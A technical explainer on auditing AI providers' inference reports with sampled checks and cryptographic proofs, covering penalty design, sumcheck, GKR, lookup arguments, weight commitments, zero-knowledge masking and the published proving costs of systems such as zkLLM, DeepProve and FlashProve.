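Taking the whole deposit at the first detection removes the incentive, but an honest operator could then lose the whole deposit to one false alarm. Shang and colleagues instead propose more checks and larger penalties after suspicious behaviour. They would also keep the deposit locked for a time after an operator leaves, to deter heavy cheating just before quitting. In simulations with a basic penalty of 20%, cheating before leaving lost money on average, but the best steady cheating strategy still gained about 3%. A basic penalty of 30% removed that gain.

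### Where penalties fail

A penalty deters only if somebody can collect it. The provider may be bankrupt, outside the courts' jurisdiction, or able to dispute the failed check for years. A deposit held by a third party helps, but only up to its value. In an agreement between rival states, there may be no authority that can impose a penalty.

The provider may also falsify reports for non-financial reasons, such as to hide what a model can do or to influence a particular decision. The auditor then has no reliable figure for g, so it can't calculate how large the penalty must be.

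The provider may also need to succeed only once. Von Stengel gives the example of repeated thefts of nuclear material, where the most valuable theft is the one that completes a bomb. If a single false report were worth $10,000 to a provider, checking 299 reports in a million would deter it only if the penalty were above $33 million. The auditor should put such valuable reports in a separate group and check a large share of them, or all of them if there are few enough.

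## Proving one sampled inference

Whichever schedule the auditor follows, every check comes down to one report, for which the provider has to prove that y = F(W, x).

Most language models are *transformers*. Each layer of a transformer multiplies matrices of weights by the numbers it receives, compares tokens with one another (*attention*), applies a nonlinear *activation function*, and normalises numbers. Matrix products account for most of the computation, and checking one takes much less work than computing it.

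### Arithmetic in a finite field

Proof systems calculate in a *finite field*. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, with each result reduced to its remainder after division by p. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9, and −3 is the same as 98. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points of a field. In a very large field, comparing them at one random point will therefore almost certainly show that they differ. Most of the methods below rely on this.

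The registered model already works in whole numbers, so the provider can repeat its calculation in the field. The provider keeps every intermediate value and includes it with the weights in the private witness. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts the conditions on these values into two types. Arithmetic relations contain only additions and multiplications. The others require a number to lie in a certain range or to be the exponential of another number, and they need a separate method.

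### Freivalds' check

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a matrix product without recomputing it. Suppose the provider reports that Y = WX, where (with a semicolon starting each new row)

W = [1 2; 3 4], X = [2 0; 1 3], Y = [4 6; 10 12].

The auditor picks a random list of numbers, say r = (2, 5), and multiplies both sides of Y = WX by it. Xr is (4, 17), so W(Xr) is (38, 80). Yr is also (38, 80), so the product passes. If the provider had reported 13 instead of 12, Yr would have been (38, 85). The auditor would have missed this error only if the second random number had been 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance in the small field. For any wrong product, the chance of missing the error is at most 1/p.

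For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. But the auditor needs the weights W to run it, and Lim and Yong point out that a commitment alone does not let an auditor multiply secret weights by r. The provider could do that multiplication but would then have to prove the result, for example with the sumcheck protocol.

### The sumcheck protocol

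*Sumcheck* lets a prover show that a long sum has a certain value, while the verifier does only a small part of the addition. Take a single output of a layer with four inputs. The weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the inputs are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the output before rounding is

1×1 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×4 = 29.

Number the four positions in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits x₁ and x₂. The weight and the input at each position are then

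w(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and v(x₁, x₂) = 1 + x₁ + 2x₂.

Every list of 2ⁿ numbers has exactly one formula of this kind in n variables with no variable squared, called the list's *multilinear extension*. The formula also gives values when x₁ and x₂ are numbers other than 0 and 1, and the protocol uses these values.

Let g be the product of w and v, and again let p = 101. The provider claims that the four values of g add up to 29, and the two sides proceed as follows.

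1. The provider adds up over x₂ only, leaving x₁ as an unknown X. It sends s₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7 + 11X + 4X².
2. The auditor checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 7 + 22 = 29. It then picks a random number, say r₁ = 5, and computes s₁(5) = 162, which is 61 in the field. The provider now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 61.
3. The provider sends s₂(X) = g(5, X) = 66 + 28X + 2X². The auditor checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 66 + 96 = 162, or 61 in the field. It picks r₂ = 3 and computes s₂(3) = 168, or 67.
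4. Only one value of g is left to check. The auditor obtains w(5, 3) = 14 and v(5, 3) = 12, and confirms that 14 × 12 = 168.

Suppose the provider claims 30 instead. It can't send the true s₁, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 29, so it sends another polynomial, such as 8 + 10X + 4X². This agrees with s₁ only at X = 1. At X = 5 it gives 158 instead of 162, so the provider enters the next round with another false claim. The last step reveals the false claim unless a random number falls on a point where the sent and true polynomials agree.

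With n rounds and polynomials of degree d, a false claim survives with probability at most

nd/|F|,

where |F| is the size of the field. In the example this is 4/101. A sum of 4,096 terms needs only 12 rounds, so with a field of realistic size the error is minute.

The provider's work also shrinks each round. After the auditor picks r₁ = 5, the provider combines the four weights into two: (1 − 5)×1 + 5×3 = 11 and (1 − 5)×2 + 5×4 = 12. After r₂ = 3, it combines these into (1 − 3)×11 + 3×12 = 14, the value of w that the auditor needs at the end.

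### From one sum to a whole network

A matrix product consists of many such sums, and one sumcheck can cover all of them. Write W(a, k) for the multilinear extension of the weight matrix, where a stands for the binary digits of the row number and k for those of the column number, and treat X and Y in the same way. The auditor picks random points a and b, and the provider proves that

Y(a, b) = Σₖ W(a, k) · X(k, b).

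If even one entry of the reported Y is wrong, its extension differs from the correct Y's extension at nearly every point. Choosing b at random therefore makes the error very likely to be caught, as choosing r at random does in Freivalds' algorithm.

Justin Thaler showed in 2013 how the provider can do this efficiently by folding each matrix at the random point, much as it folded the four weights above. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a text of 1,024 tokens, the ordinary product takes 17 billion multiplications, while the two matrices to be folded have only 21 million entries in total. Qu and colleagues speed up the folding further by skipping the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two. They also compute common products in advance, which is possible because the model's integers are small.

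The sumcheck ends with two values, W(a, c) and X(c, b), where c is another random point. The provider can show that W(a, c) is correct with its commitment to the weights. X(c, b) is a claim about the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. Another sumcheck turns it into a claim about the previous layer's input, and so on. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced this chaining in 2008, and it is known as *GKR* after their initials.

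The proof therefore runs backwards through the network, starting from the reported output. In Sable it ends at the *embedding table*, which lists the numbers the model assigns to each token. The provider has committed to this table along with the weights, so the last claim connects the calculation to the tokens of the recorded input. The error probabilities of the sumchecks add up, but each is tiny.

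In the original GKR protocol, each layer can take input only from the one before it, so a network's weights would have to pass through every earlier layer to reach the one that uses them. Qu and colleagues credit zkCNN and related work with letting each layer take its weights directly from the committed data. An additional sumcheck merges the resulting claims about those data into one.

### Lookups for softmax, activation functions and normalisation

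Exponentials, square roots and rounding are awkward to express with additions and multiplications, so proof systems use tables instead. Each table lists every permitted input with its output, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Take an activation function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone, with inputs from −2 to 2. The auditor first picks a random number β and merges each pair into a single number, input + β × output. If β is 10, the table's five pairs become −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. Suppose a layer used the inputs 1, 2 and 1. Its merged pairs are 11, 22 and 11, and the provider states that it used 11 twice and 22 once. *LogUp*, a widely used lookup method, compares the two sides as sums of fractions:

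1/(Z − 11) + 1/(Z − 22) + 1/(Z − 11) = 2/(Z − 11) + 1/(Z − 22).

The left side comes from the layer and the right side from the table and the stated counts. If the provider had claimed that input 1 gives output 2, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 21), and no count could produce that term on the right. The auditor tests the equation at a random Z, and a sumcheck-based calculation adds up the fractions. The provider must commit to its pairs before it learns β, and to the counts before it learns Z.

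This method can fail when the field is small. If the provider used the same false pair exactly p times, where p is the field's prime, the fractions would add up to p/(Z − 21), which is 0 in the field, and the false pair would go undetected. Sable makes about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, and its prime is only about 2.1 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than the prime and counts each group separately.

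Sable combines table lookups with arithmetic to prove *softmax*, the step in attention that turns scores into shares. It finds the largest score in a row and subtracts every other score from it. It then looks up an exponential for each difference. The table gives 1,024 for a difference of zero and smaller numbers for larger differences. If three tokens get 1,024, 512 and 256, the total is 1,792 and their shares are 57%, 29% and 14%. Another table supplies the reciprocal of the total, so the proof needs no division. Because Sable subtracts the largest score first and uses a common scale, one exponential table serves every layer.

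Normalisation requires the reciprocal of a square root. Sable's table for this covers only the number's leading 16 bits, and a shift accounts for the rest. The table for SiLU, the model's activation function, has about 33,000 entries.

zkGPT avoids some tables by having the provider supply the answer as *advice*, which the proof then only has to check. Division works as in the earlier rounding example. For the square root of 50, the provider supplies 7, and the proof shows that 50 is at least 7² and less than 8². According to Qu and colleagues, earlier systems used hundreds or thousands of conditions for a single operation of this kind.

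A range check is itself a lookup in a table of all the numbers in the range, but a table of 2³² numbers would be enormous. zkGPT uses a lookup method called *Lasso*, which splits a query into several queries to much smaller tables. For example, to check that a number fits in 32 bits, the prover splits it into four bytes and looks up each byte in a table of 256 entries.

### Committing to the weights once

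After all the sumchecks, the auditor still needs values such as w(5, 3) = 14. If the provider could simply state them, it could choose values that made the last equation hold. A *polynomial commitment* prevents this. The provider commits to the weights at registration and can later *open* the commitment at any point by stating the value there, along with a short proof that the value belongs to the committed weights.

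One family of these commitments uses elliptic curves and includes HyperKZG, the scheme in Lim and Yong's prototype. The proofs are short, but somebody has to generate the public parameters and destroy the secret used to create them.

The other family uses only hash functions. Before hashing, the provider lengthens the list of weights with a *Reed–Solomon code*, the kind of redundancy that lets a scratched CD play. Sable doubles the length. If two lists differ in a single weight, their encodings then differ in more than half of their positions, so a modest number of random checks exposes a wrong encoding. The provider then repeatedly halves the encoded list, as it halved the weights in the sumcheck, until only the value at the requested point remains. This approach doesn't require trusting anyone with a secret, but the proofs are larger. That looks like a good trade for an audit between parties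 who distrust each other, because the auditor receives only a few hundred proofs a day.

The commitment depends only on the weights, so the provider makes it once for each registered version and reuses it for every proof. In Sable the auditor must also know that every weight lies between −127 and 127, since larger weights could make sums wrap around the prime. Anyone can check this for a public model. For a secret model, Solberg suggests a single range proof at registration.

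Some commitments that hide the weights must be renewed after a limited number of proofs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one commitment in FlashProve covers roughly 16 million requests. Solberg gives the underlying limit as 688,127 batches. A provider that proved all of its million daily requests would have to renew the commitment about every 16 days. At 300 checks a day, the commitment would last more than six years, even if each check used a whole batch. Song proposes a commitment without such a limit.

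### Removing the interaction

In the sumcheck the auditor sends a fresh random number in every round. A Sable proof needs about a million of them. With the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the provider computes them itself by hashing everything that came before:

r₁ = H(statement, commitments, s₁), r₂ = H(statement, commitments, s₁, r₁, s₂).

The provider still can't know r₁ when it chooses s₁, because any change to s₁ changes r₁. It writes all of its messages to a file, and the auditor recomputes the hashes. The hash has to cover the whole statement, or the provider could choose the missing part after seeing the random numbers.

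A cheat can now retry in private as often as it likes. In the field of 101 numbers, it would get past the first round after about 50 attempts. With a prime of 2.1 billion and a sum of 4,096 terms, the error bound is about 1 in 89 million, and an ordinary computer can easily make that many attempts. Sable therefore takes the random numbers for its sumchecks from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. Solberg puts the error of the complete proof at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, which is small enough to make retrying pointless. This figure includes the effect of a puzzle that takes a cheat about a billion hashes to solve.

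### Hiding the weights

Nothing so far makes the proof zero-knowledge. In the worked example, the auditor learned that w(5, 3) = 14. Written in terms of the four secret weights, this is the equation

8w₀₀ − 12w₀₁ − 10w₁₀ + 15w₁₁ = 14.

Four proofs with different random numbers would normally give the auditor four equations, enough to solve for all four weights.

Repeated proofs also reveal the weights of a full-size model. Each Sable proof opens the encoded weights at 153 random places per column, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight. An auditor who demanded 300 proofs a day could reconstruct the model in about two months. Solberg says that Sable is not zero-knowledge and is meant for models with public weights.

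Lim and Yong's prototype also lacks masking. They use "zkML" as the established name of the research area but call their own output "sampled arithmetic proofs". A provider with secret weights should therefore look for a stated zero-knowledge property rather than rely on "zk" in a description.

A provider needs to mask three things:

- **The commitments.** It mixes random values into the encoded weights and adds salt to the hashes, so that the opened places reveal nothing.
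- **The messages in each round.** It commits to a random polynomial h beforehand and states its sum. The auditor picks a random number c, and the sumcheck then runs on g + c·h. The polynomials that the provider sends look random, but a false sum for g still makes the combined sum false, except with a tiny probability.
- **The values at the end**, such as the 14 above, and the totals from the lookups.

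*Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) hides the messages by another method, called *BlindFold*. The provider sends commitments to its numbers instead of the numbers themselves. It then has to prove that the hidden numbers would pass the verifier's checks, which form a small set of equations. To do this, it makes up a random solution to a slightly relaxed version of the same equations and commits to that too. The verifier picks a random number, which the provider uses to combine the two solutions. If the real value is 14, the made-up value is 60 and the verifier's number is 7, the combined value is 14 + 7×60 = 434, or 30 modulo 101. Since the made-up value could have been anything, 30 is compatible with every possible real value. The verifier can combine the commitments in the same way to check that the combined solution is genuine.

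Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Anthropic also warns that proving time might leak information about the weights, a risk this version does not address. An audit could reduce any such leak by having the provider deliver each day's proofs together at a fixed time.

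### One proof for a whole reply

A language model generates a reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The obvious way to prove a reply is to prove each step separately. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the provider would make 500 proofs over texts of 1,000 to 1,499 tokens. If no proof reused work from earlier ones, the proofs would cover 624,750 token positions in total.

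The provider can avoid nearly all of this work because the reply already exists when the proof begins. In these models, attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so one forward pass over the prompt and the finished reply gives the same scores as the original step-by-step generation. The pass covers 1,499 positions because the model never takes its last token as input. For greedy decoding, the proof must then show that the recorded token had the highest score at each of the 500 positions where the model chose a token. This requires another set of range checks to show that the recorded token's score minus any other token's score is not negative. If scores tie, the recorded token must be the one that the registered rules select.

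This shortcut fails if later tokens can affect earlier ones through rounding, for instance when the software picks one rounding scale based on the whole text. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses scales that depend on the weights but not on the input.

An audit needs proofs of this kind, because a report covers the whole reply.

### How the designs differ

Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM in 2024. It combined sumchecks for matrix products with its own lookup method and a separate protocol for attention, and it handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. Papers disagree about how much of an inference it covers. Xia and colleagues describe it as proving one forward pass, but in *DeepProve* (2026), Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues say that it covers only specific components, such as softmax.

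The later systems mostly use the same ingredients but organise them differently.

| System | Method | Language models tested | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Sumchecks, own lookup method, special attention protocol | Up to 13 billion parameters | One forward pass, or parts of it |
| zkGPT (2025) | GKR with Lasso lookups and advice | GPT-2 | One forward pass |
| DeepProve (2026) | Sumchecks and lookups for each type of operation | GPT-2, Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | All tokens of a reply |
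| zkAgent (2026) | One pass over a finished transcript | GPT-2 | A transcript with several steps and tool results |
| Jolt Atlas (2026) | Lookups and sumchecks applied to a standard model format | nanoGPT (250,000 parameters), GPT-2 | One run of the model |

zkGPT concentrates on making the non-arithmetic steps cheaper. It merges neighbouring rounding steps, so that there are fewer ranges to check. It also stores the rounded results as committed advice, which makes the checks of different layers independent of each other and lets the processor work on them at the same time. Gailly and colleagues call it a partial implementation for a single token.

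DeepProve's main contribution is to certify the finished output sequence instead of encoding the generation process. zkAgent does something similar for *agents*, programs in which a language model calls outside tools. It also covers the steps at either end of the network, embedding lookup and token selection. For each tool result, it adds a proof that the data came from a particular website or that a particular program ran. This would matter in an audit of agents, because a provider could otherwise invent a search result and prove a correct inference on it.

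Jolt Atlas takes models in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and treats each one as a graph of operations on arrays of numbers. Each operation gets its own sumcheck, and the results of one become the claims for another. To keep the tables small, Benno and colleagues adjust the network so that its activation functions receive a narrower range of inputs. They criticise DeepProve's reliance on GKR, which they consider slower than a protocol designed for matrix products. They also reported that DeepProve's latest open-source code did not prove that array lookups returned the right entries. If so, a provider using that code could feed the model the embeddings of a different prompt. Gailly and colleagues, who published their DeepProve paper some months later, claim to verify the full inference.

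None of the five systems has been shown to prove a complete reply from a large commercial model. FlashProve, the closest in size, hides the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, but it handles only 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one of them. Sable proves complete replies from a 32-billion-parameter model but doesn't hide the weights. A provider with a secret model therefore can't yet use any of these systems unmodified for an audit, although the methods for combining their strengths are known.

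### What the auditor holds and does

The auditor's program takes five inputs. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) writes it as

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π) → accept or reject,

where A is the architecture, x and y are the input and output, Com(W) is the commitment to the weights, and π is the proof.

The auditor also needs a fingerprint of everything else that affects the result, such as the lookup tables and the shifts used in rounding. In Sable, a public registry supplies both this fingerprint and the weight commitment. Solberg warns that the auditor must never take either from the provider at the time of the proof, because a provider that chose the tables could choose which function is proved. If the commitment uses elliptic curves, the auditor also needs the public parameters.

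For each sampled report, the auditor then does the following:

1. It checks the hashes that connect the report to the root of the day's list.
2. It compares the commitment and fingerprint in the proof with the registered ones.
3. It tokenises the recorded text and confirms that the proof is about those tokens.
4. It recomputes every random number by hashing the provider's messages in order.
5. It checks each round of each sumcheck, the totals of the lookups, and the openings of the commitments.

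If any step fails, the report fails its check. With FlashProve, the auditor downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof of about 19 MB for each report, for a total of less than 6 GB for 300 checks.

The verifying software deserves at least as much care as the proofs. FlashProve comes with a fast verifier written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. According to Help Net Security, a Lean proof shows that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. An auditor checking 300 proofs a day could run the fast verifier on all of them and the slow one on a random few.

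## What one proof costs today

Making the proofs takes nearly all the computing in a sampled audit. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, takes about nine seconds on one graphics processor to prove a run of a 400-billion-parameter model over 1,024 tokens. A busy server uses roughly an eighth of a second of processor time to run the model on the same text. Several other published provers take many minutes for text of this length, even with far smaller models.

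### Published timings

Most timings come from the people who built the systems. Xia and colleagues collected many of them in November 2026 and ran several provers on their own machines. The table converts the results to seconds of proving per token. (The A100 and the newer H100 are data-centre graphics processors.)

| System | Model | Text | Hardware | Seconds per token | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
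| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 0.39 | Developers |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 0.75, extrapolated from one layer | Xia and colleagues |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Probably 32 tokens | Server CPU | 0.68 | Developers |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Whole sequences | CPU | 0.34 | Developers |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Whole sequences | CPU | 0.70 | Developers |
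| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 512 tokens | CPU, 24 threads | 1.05 | Xia and colleagues |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 tokens | Server CPU | 0.30 | Developers |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 tokens, main operations only | One A100 | 0.26 | Developers |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | One H100 | 0.009 | Developers |

The rows are not directly comparable. Read literally, they suggest that proving a token takes about as long for GPT-2 as for a model a hundred times larger. Much of this is due to hardware, since the GPT-2 proofs ran on CPUs and the proofs for larger models ran on GPUs. The proofs also cover different things. The 131 seconds that *zkLLMPoT* reports for its largest model is the total for the operations it covers, while DeepProve's rates are for complete generated sequences. The systems also differ in security level, finite field and rounding, and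 Xia and colleagues deliberately don't rank them.

Proving time also depends on the number of processors. A preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues gives a proving time of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single processor core, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of published figures from August 2026. At that rate, a thousand-token answer would take more than 41 hours. Gailly and colleagues spread DeepProve's work over several machines and raised its speed from 174 tokens a minute to as many as 1,855. This shortens the wait for a proof, but the provider still has to pay for all the machines.

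FlashProve is far faster than the other systems in the table, proving about 110 tokens a second. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic's technical report, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, more than 5,000 times as long. These are again developers' figures. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists a team from Anthropic, two universities and companies that build proof systems. Outsiders can rerun the code, although Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that its repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact.

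### Checking two of the published figures

Xia and colleagues tested zkLLM on one of the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. The proof took 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds for 2,048. At the second rate, proving all 32 layers would take about 25.5 minutes. zkLLM's developers reported 803 seconds, or just over 13 minutes, for a model nearly twice as large. Xia and colleagues used a refactored version of the public code, artificial weights and a different version of the A100 GPU, and they present their extrapolation as context rather than a failed replication.

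They also report that proving one layer took 341 times as long as an ordinary run at 1,024 tokens and 249 times as long at 2,048. These ratios probably understate how much longer proving takes than running. Dividing 47.8 seconds by 249 gives an ordinary run of 0.19 seconds. An A100 can do at most about 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add operations a second, and a full pass of this model over 2,048 tokens takes about 14 trillion. All 32 layers should therefore take between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, and a single layer only a few thousandths of a second. So the 0.19 seconds looks like the time for the whole model. If so, the reported ratio compares a proof of one layer with a run of all 32, and the like-for-like ratio is around 8,000. A similar estimate using the developers' own 803 seconds gives a ratio of about 2,000.

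The speed check on DeepProve went better. Its developers reported 64 tokens a minute for the small Gemma 3 model on a 24-core processor with 512-token texts. Xia and colleagues used the same settings on their own machine and got 57.1 tokens a minute, 11% less.

However, DeepProve starts its proving timer only after it has run the integer model and recorded every intermediate value. In Xia and colleagues' test on an ordinary processor, this preparation took 67% of the total of 1,615 seconds. The figure of 57.1 tokens a minute almost exactly matches the prover's speed over the remaining third of the time. Over the full time, its speed was about 19 tokens a minute. On a graphics processor, preparation took only 3% to 6% of the time for prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, so including it barely changes the speed.

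### How the cost depends on the length of the text

With a graphics processor, DeepProve took 270 seconds to prove a run over 64 tokens, 509 seconds for 256 tokens and 1,278 seconds for 1,024. The longest run had 16 times as many tokens as the shortest but took less than five times as long to prove, so the proving time per token fell from 4.2 seconds to 1.2.

Some of the proving work stays the same however long the prompt is, because the prover always has to open its commitment to the same number of weights. In VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues' system for proving steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 seconds to 54.6.

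Proving time can also rise in jumps. DeepProve took 1,319 seconds for a prompt of 64 tokens with 512 generated tokens, slightly longer than for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and the two proofs were almost exactly the same size. This is probably because the prover pads each text to the next power of two, so 576 tokens take about as long to prove as 1,024.

A provider with many short requests can't use a benchmark of long ones to estimate its proving overhead. If the computation needed for inference is proportional to length, DeepProve's proving overhead relative to inference is more than three times as high at 64 tokens as at 1,024.

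The trend reverses for very long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in attention. The same growth occurs in an ordinary run, but a prover has to account for each of the resulting values.

### Where the time goes

A prover first repeats the inference in a form that suits proofs but not the hardware. AI chips are fast because they have special units for multiplying matrices of small numbers, typically 8 or 16 bits wide. Proof systems use finite fields whose numbers are 31 to 64 bits wide in some recent designs and about 256 bits wide in systems based on elliptic curves. To multiply two 256-bit numbers, a processor that works with 32 bits at a time has to split each number into eight pieces, multiply each piece of one by each piece of the other, which takes 64 multiplications, and then reduce the result modulo the prime. According to Xia and colleagues,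 provers left the matrix units of graphics processors unused until very recently.

The witness also takes a lot of memory. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, though not all at once.

The prover must then commit to the values in the witness. Hash-based schemes require encoding and hashing every value, while elliptic-curve schemes require adding up millions of curve points. In one hash-based system, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a claim about them took 463 seconds on a powerful server processor. Sumchecks and lookups add further passes over the same data.

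Xia and colleagues found that no single step dominates in every system. Their main results for inference were:

- **zkLLM** spent 36% of its time opening commitments and about 32% computing the witness at 1,024 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the witness took 44% and the openings 26%.
- **DeepProve** on a graphics processor spent 18% to 25% of its time making commitments and 5% to 9% opening them. Another 45% to 63% went to a mixture of sumchecks and lookups that its timers can't separate.
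- **Expander**, another prover, spent 80% to 85% of its time on sumchecks when it proved a single transformer block.

A faster way to open commitments would therefore help zkLLM noticeably, especially with short prompts, but would make almost no difference to Expander.

### Memory

A prover can run out of memory long before it becomes too slow. Data transfers took at most 8% of the proving time where Xia and colleagues measured them, but DeepProve crashed on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory while it was still committing to the small Gemma 3 model, because the model's vocabulary table was too large. It worked on a GPU with 80 gigabytes. It also needed 60 gigabytes of host memory for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024. Xia and colleagues could not get DeepProve to prove a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration, partly for lack of memory and partly because of a software bug.

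At 4 bits per weight, the model's 400 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes, more than an H100 graphics processor can store. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve uses about 290 gigabytes of host memory and passes the weights through the graphics processor in layer-sized pieces. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each token uses only some of the weights, here about 17 billion. The prover handles only those, which accounts for much of its speed. A model that used all 400 billion weights for every token would take much longer to run and to prove.

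FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, so its timings are of little use for estimating how long it would take to prove long conversations. Providers whose customers send whole documents have no FlashProve timings for that workload.

### Commitments, proof sizes and verification

FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, about as long as proving 250 full-length requests. One commitment covers millions of requests, so it adds almost nothing to the average time per proof. It matters more for providers that change their models every few days. DeepProve's one-off setup took between 295 and 460 seconds, longer than proving a 64-token text.

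Proofs grow slowly with the length of the text. DeepProve's proofs grew from 12.7 megabytes at 64 tokens to 18.1 megabytes at 1,024, and verification time rose from 2.8 to 5.1 seconds. zkLLM reports proofs under 200 kilobytes.

Verifying a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on a processor with 24 threads and about 21 seconds on a single thread. Because the extra threads speed up a single proof only slightly, an auditor with such a processor should verify many proofs in parallel if the machine has enough memory.

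Even 17 seconds is over a hundred times the graphics-processor time that a busy server uses for the same text. Verification is computationally light only in that it needs no graphics processor.

Designers can trade proof size against proving and verification time to some extent. When Xia and colleagues switched Expander from elliptic-curve commitments to hash-based ones, the proof of a single block grew about sevenfold, to 6.6 megabytes. Verification time fell from about 6 seconds to 2.4, and proving time fell by about a third. The switch also changed the finite field, so the commitments may not account for the whole difference.

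### How the baseline changes the proving ratio

To compare proofs with ordinary operation, an audit needs the *proving ratio*

R = cost of proving one inference / cost of running it.

The cost of an inference depends heavily on how the provider runs it. To generate a token, a graphics processor has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request. Production servers therefore *batch* requests, processing many at the same time so that they can use each weight they read for the whole batch.

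Suppose a proof takes 100 seconds on one graphics processor and the request takes 10 seconds when run on its own, so R is 10. If the processor instead handles 50 requests together in 20 seconds, each request uses 0.4 seconds of processor time, and R rises to 250 even though the proof takes just as long. Measuring R without batching therefore understates what proofs would cost a real provider relative to its normal bill.

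FlashProve's developers compared it with a demanding baseline, the widely used model-serving program vLLM, running the same model in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve used about 72 times as much graphics-processor time per token as vLLM across the runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load, when vLLM is most efficient. These ratios imply that vLLM processed about 7,900 tokens a second on each graphics processor across the runs and 10,300 at the heaviest load.

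The speed of serving a single user is a less suitable baseline, because no provider could afford to serve a million requests a day one user at a time. NVIDIA advertises that eight of its newer Blackwell processors can serve this model at over 1,000 tokens a second for each user. With only one user connected, that would be about 125 tokens a second per processor, slightly more than the 110 that FlashProve can prove, and R would seem to be close to 1.

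The R of 72 may nevertheless be too high for some providers. Ticong reports that the vLLM baseline measured prompt processing. A server reads a prompt all at once but generates a reply token by token, which costs more per token. The proof covers the finished text in one pass, so it treats prompt and reply tokens alike. According to Ticong, FlashProve's developers found no measurable difference in speed when they checked every token of the reply instead of only one. If half of a request's tokens belong to the reply, and each of these costs five times as much to serve as a prompt token, the average token costs three times as much as in the benchmark, and R falls from 72 to 24.

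The arithmetic used for serving also affects the comparison. Ticong reports that when FlashProve's developers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A provider that wants to pass a strict audit would therefore have to serve the integer model, while the baseline is a fast floating-point server. If integer serving is slower, dividing by its cost gives a lower R, but only because the provider pays more for every request. It is clearer to keep the current serving cost as the baseline and count any extra cost of integer serving separately.

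Finally, both costs should be given in money if the hardware differs. DeepProve's developers ran it on ordinary processors, and an hour on one of these is much cheaper than an hour on an H100. Xia and colleagues cite slowdowns of 24 to about 1,000 times for DeepProve, a range too wide to use without knowing what each number compares. Published ratios can also be wrong. noze found that a 2026 paper, *The Cost of Intelligence*, described a slowdown "on the order of" 1,000 directly after giving times of 0.008 seconds for running a small network and 0.6 seconds for proving it, which is a ratio of 75.

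For planning, an R of about 100 seems reasonable if FlashProve can handle the model and text length. A provider using one of the older systems should expect an R in the thousands. In either case, the provider should measure R on a sample of its own requests, using its own servers at their normal load.

### Attestable's claim

Attestable, an Israeli start-up, claims speeds similar to FlashProve's. Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv* reports that the company was founded in July 2025, hired several people from StarkWare, a developer of zero-knowledge proofs for blockchains, and had no product in February 2026. In August 2026 Attestable announced that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical for AI.

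Its technical post, *Proving LLMs at scale*, gives results for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, on one H100. According to noze's summary, the prover handled 53 tokens a second for a single text of about 16,000 tokens, and 77 for a batch of four texts of about 4,000 tokens each. At those rates, the long text would take about five minutes and the batch about three and a half. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes in size (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte), and verification took 157 to 648 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

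The post describes these as alpha results, with much optimisation still to do. The system limits texts to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model accepts. It converts matrix products to integer arithmetic and leaves the other operations in floating point. The company does not report the prover's memory use.

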